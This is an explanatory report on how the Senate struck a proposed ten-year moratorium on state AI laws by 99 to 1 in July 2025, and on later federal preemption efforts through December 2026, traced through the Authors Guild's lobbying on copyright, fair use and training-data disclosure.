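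Creators' groups rejected the deal within a day. McAnally (2025), the executive director of Songwriters of North America, wrote to senators on 30 June that for many songwriters state law had been "the only immediate and accessible avenue to fight back". McAnally objected to "any moratorium", so better-drafted exemptions would not have satisfied the group. Four music organisations, including the Future of Music Coalition and the Society of Composers & Lyricists, signed the 130 organisations' letter, but the Authors Guild did not. The Writers Guild of America East, which is separate from the Authors Guild, asked people to call their senators, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

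Other opponents had different objections. Calemine (2025), writing for the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, called the compromise "dangerously worse" than the original in one way, because its burden test could block even long-established common-law claims, such as negligence. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, complained that the senators had not consulted it when they wrote the child-safety exemption.

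### The vote on 1 July

Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of Monday, 30 June, during a long session of votes on amendments. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". On the Senate floor she argued that Congress had "proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". She named two stalled bills that would protect creators, the NO FAKES Act and the COPIED Act, and said the states had acted where Congress had not.

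Cruz formally offered the compromise on Blackburn's behalf in the early hours of 1 July and then withdrew it, as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) records. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*, Cruz said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" and that it "protected the rights of creative artists". He blamed "outside interests" for its failure. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted that he listed China and California's governor among the opponents, but none of the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also objected.

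Sen. Marsha Blackburn then proposed removing the whole section. A draft of the amendment from her office lists her and Cantwell as sponsors, and its operative text is "Strike section 40012." Some accounts add Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, or Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Markey had filed a separate amendment with Cantwell on 30 June to do the same, which may explain the confusion.

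The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment 99 to 1. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), which copies the congressional data, lists it as Record Vote 363 on 1 July. The Daily Caller News Foundation placed the vote shortly after 4 a.m., while EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) put it at around 4:30. Senators had voted at least 45 times in the session by then, and this was the only amendment they had passed.

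Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He had just announced his retirement and was planning to oppose the entire budget bill. His reason for the vote is unclear, but hostility to artists is unlikely, because in 2026 he co-sponsored a new version of the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness.

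The Senate passed the budget bill later on 1 July. The House could have tried to restore the moratorium, but some of its Republicans had turned against it. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among those who said they would not support a final bill that contained it, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The bill became Public Law 119-21 on 4 July without any limit on state AI laws.

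The Human Artistry Campaign thanked Blackburn and Cantwell and applauded the Senate's "resounding rejection of AI without guardrails". It told Music Business Worldwide that the proposal would have stopped states from passing new laws on training transparency and voice clones. That overstated the proposal, because the Senate version barred states only from enforcing such laws, and only if they took the money. Mitch Glazier, who heads the Recording Industry Association of America, said the vote showed "a widespread recognition that respect for human creativity does not impede" success in AI.

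### How much creators mattered

Glazier's reading gives creators too much credit. The headline of the Associated Press report by Brown and O'Brien (2025), *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, refers to objections from state officials. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributed the Republican revolt to worries about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Performers had a direct interest in the deepfake issue, but so did parents and politicians.

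Creators did, however, have access to Senator Blackburn, whose vote may have been decisive. Andrews counted her among four Republican senators who had vocally opposed the provision from the start of the Senate debate. With the 47 Democrats, they had 51 votes, just enough to remove it. If Blackburn had stood by the compromise and nobody had taken her place, the opponents would have had 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Cruz said that the deal could have "passed easily" with her support. He had an interest in saying so, and the governors' letter might have moved other Republicans, but the count was close enough to make his claim plausible.

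In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a statement her office issued on 1 July, Sen. Marsha Blackburn said that the provision could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". The compromise had tried to satisfy the first two groups, but organisations speaking for both had rejected it. Either rejection might have been enough to change her mind. Artists' voices and likenesses were clearly among her main concerns, but she hardly mentioned training-data disclosure, the issue closest to the Guild's interests.

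The 99 votes are also a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption, since Cruz voted to remove his own provision. With the compromise gone, senators could either vote to keep a ten-year pause that was about to lose or join the majority. Republicans who voted to keep it would have gone on record against 17 governors of their own party for no practical gain. A vote on the compromise would have been a much better test of opinion if Blackburn had still backed it.

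Blackburn wanted Congress to override state law eventually, but she objected to blocking laws like Tennessee's while offering artists no federal protection in return. She said that states should be free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy online. A week after the vote, Blackburn (2025) added the NO FAKES Act to that list in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. The 2026 version of that bill, which she sponsored with Tillis and others, would preempt future state laws on digital replicas, according to her office's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*.

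## The Guild and later attempts to override state AI laws, July 2025 to December 2026

After the Senate voted 99–1 to strip one bill of its provision blocking state AI laws, supporters of preemption soon tried other routes. By December 2026 these included the annual defence bill, an executive order, a proposed policy statement from a federal agency and several bills in Congress, but none had produced a federal statute. The Guild's record contains no position on most of these attempts. The Guild spent the period lobbying for federal copyright protection, and in April 2026 it endorsed a bill whose sponsor promised one national rulebook for AI.

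### What the Guild sought in 2025

Later in July 2025 the Guild welcomed a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. In its statement, the Guild stressed that the bill would bar AI companies from using copyrighted works without permission and would let individual creators sue in federal court, but it did not mention state law.

That autumn the White House asked the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. In comments of 27 October, the Authors Guild (2025) defended only copyright and licensing. It argued that nobody proposes to excuse AI companies from paying for electricity or programmers, and that books are just as necessary to their products. It added that licences were available and cheap compared with data centres. The Guild was mainly concerned with professional work that people produce to sell, and did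 not ask companies to license everything on the open web.

The comments also called for a new law that would confirm that creators may form organisations to negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust rules. Musicians have licensed their work through such organisations for decades.

The Guild did not mention state law here, but that is weak evidence of its views because the White House had asked about federal rules. The Guild did call the argument that America must relax its rules to beat China "a red herring." Supporters of the moratorium had used that argument against state AI laws, but the Guild was answering it only as an argument against copyright.

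### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump supported the idea, but members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. The Authors Guild's advocacy log has no entry on the attempt. Its December entries are about an Amazon Kindle feature and the Anthropic settlement.

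Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directs the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for their "non-deployment" BEAD broadband money, the part not needed for building networks. The National Law Review noted that the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also had to assess such laws, and that their findings could guide which laws the task force challenges.

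An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to sue and persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, which is harder because Congress has not passed a general AI statute. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The broadband condition is also open to challenge, because the Senate had voted to remove a similar one five months earlier. AB 2013, California's training-data law, took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump signed the order.

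Federal pressure can still matter without a court victory. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a law that mainly requires notices to consumers, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have caused the change, since Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025.

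On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. According to Broadband Breakfast, it was still uncertain in late November whether the task force or the FTC would win a court ruling before Congress passed a statute. Neither the order nor the FTC's proposal appears in the Guild's log.

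### What Blackburn's bill would give creators

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, released her own plan for federal AI law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on 18 March 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), the discussion draft was nearly 300 pages long and combined proposals from both parties.

The most important clause for writers concerns fair use, the defence that had succeeded for AI training in the Anthropic and Meta cases. *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, states that copying a work without permission to train AI "shall not constitute fair use". The clause has no exception for academic research or casual posts on the open web, so it goes further than the Guild's October comments,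 in which the Guild accepted that companies need not license all online content.

The draft also covers models built by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The law would presume that such a model contains the copyrighted material used to develop it. To rebut that presumption, the developer would need clear and convincing evidence either that it had used only authorised material, or that the new model did not contain and could not reproduce any copyrighted expression from the original model's training data.

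The draft also contains the TRAIN Act, which the Guild had backed since July 2025. A novelist who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her book could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena, and the developer would have to hand over copies or records identifying her works. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the book unless it proved otherwise.

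This procedure resembles the one in California's failed AB 412. But it would not replace AB 2013, because the novelist would have to keep the records confidential, so the public would learn nothing about the training data.

Senator Marsha Blackburn previewed an earlier version in December 2025. It would have given writers more information by requiring developers to publish records of their training data, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. It would also have protected collective licensing from antitrust law, as the Guild had requested in October. Both provisions were gone by March.

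### How much state law it would override

Blackburn presented the March draft as a replacement for the states' efforts. In the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she blamed a "patchwork of state laws" for holding back innovation and called for "one federal rulebook". The preemption clauses that matter most here are much narrower than that:

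- **Voice and likeness:** A new federal right would replace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films. Claims that already existed the day before enactment would survive, so Tennessee could keep its ELVIS Act. A state that had no such law would be too late to create one for those works, although it could still act on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.
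- **Liability for harm:** The draft's rules on defective AI products would override state law only where the two conflict.
- **Chatbots:** States could keep any law that protects chatbot users at least as well as the draft's section on age checks and AI companions.
- **Generally applicable law:** A final clause preserves laws of this kind, including common law, even when they address AI.

AB 2013 does not fit that final clause easily, because it singles out generative AI. But it would need an exemption only if another clause overrode it, and none of the sections on copyright or training data does. A developer could argue that Congress had implicitly ruled out public disclosure by choosing confidential subpoenas. That argument looks weak, because a company could both publish the summary California requires and answer subpoenas.

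Law firms described the draft differently. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) listed "preempting state law" among the draft's broad implications. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) said the draft would override certain state rules but might leave the states substantial room to regulate. The text supports Barnes & Thornburg's account. Latham's description fits the December version better, because that version would also have overridden state laws on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risks.

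### The Guild's endorsement

On 22 April 2026 Blackburn published statements from the draft's supporters, including the Guild, the Motion Picture Association and the Recording Industry Association of America. The Guild urged Congress to advance the legislation and said it offered "clarity and legal certainty" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, 2026). Blackburn's office cut parts of the Guild's statement, and the published passages do not mention state law.

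Guild staff and board members visited Congress on 20 and 21 May and held twelve meetings, including one with Blackburn. The Guild then explained its reasons more fully in *Authors Go to Washington*, where the only reason it gave for supporting the draft was the fair-use clause, which it called "a foundational principle the Guild has long championed".

The Human Artistry Campaign objected in 2025 that Congress was blocking state laws without first setting a federal minimum. Blackburn's draft sets such a minimum for creators and overrides little of the state law they rely on, so the Guild could support it without abandoning the coalition's position.

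The endorsement is harder to reconcile with the campaign's objection given what others wanted from the bill. Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, praised it in the same release as a way to end the "50-state patchwork". The White House had published its own legislative framework two days after Blackburn's draft, and Lennett described its preemption as "sweeping" in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). Negotiators could have combined that preemption with a weaker fair-use clause, or with none. The Guild set no public condition about state law that would have required it to withdraw its support.

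The text of the draft supports the more charitable interpretation, because the Guild endorsed a bill that would probably have left AB 2013 in force. The risk was in later versions. The draft would also have hurt creators immediately by preventing states without replica laws from writing their own for songs, films and other expressive works.

The Guild's other requests in May suggest what it would want from a federal law that replaced state ones. It supported the CLEAR Act, which would require developers to file public notice of the copyrighted works they had used. That would restore the public disclosure missing from Blackburn's draft and give writers more information than the summaries AB 2013 requires. The Guild also wanted developers to obtain consent before training, label AI-generated text and be accountable for the harm their systems cause. Together these measures would cover most of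 what the Guild had sought in California, but it did not publicly offer to give up state laws in exchange.

### The House bills

Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the moratorium in 2025, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have overridden state laws "related to AI development" for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Training a model is part of developing it, so the bill could have overridden a law like AB 2013.

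Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal rules. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan (2026) said that every large developer of the most advanced models would have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess its precautions against catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Federal and state authorities would enforce the rules together. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. For writers, the federal rules would have been a poor substitute for AB 2013, because an assessment of catastrophic risk does not reveal whose books a developer has used.

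By late July Obernolte and Trahan had a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reports. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and rules for the businesses and people who use AI. AB 2013 is probably safe under this wording, since it already exists and concerns the contents of training data. The Guild's log has no entry on either House bill.

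On 19 November, Trahan proposed a further change, which she calls "floor preemption". The federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast described the FRONTIER Act as the leading bill on the subject and asked who would decide whether a state law was "more protective". Companies and states could spend years litigating that question.

Congress had passed neither Blackburn's draft nor the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and predicts that differing state laws will persist, though a federal standard could follow. If the new Congress adopts Trahan's approach, California could probably keep AB 2013 and try again to pass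 AB 412.
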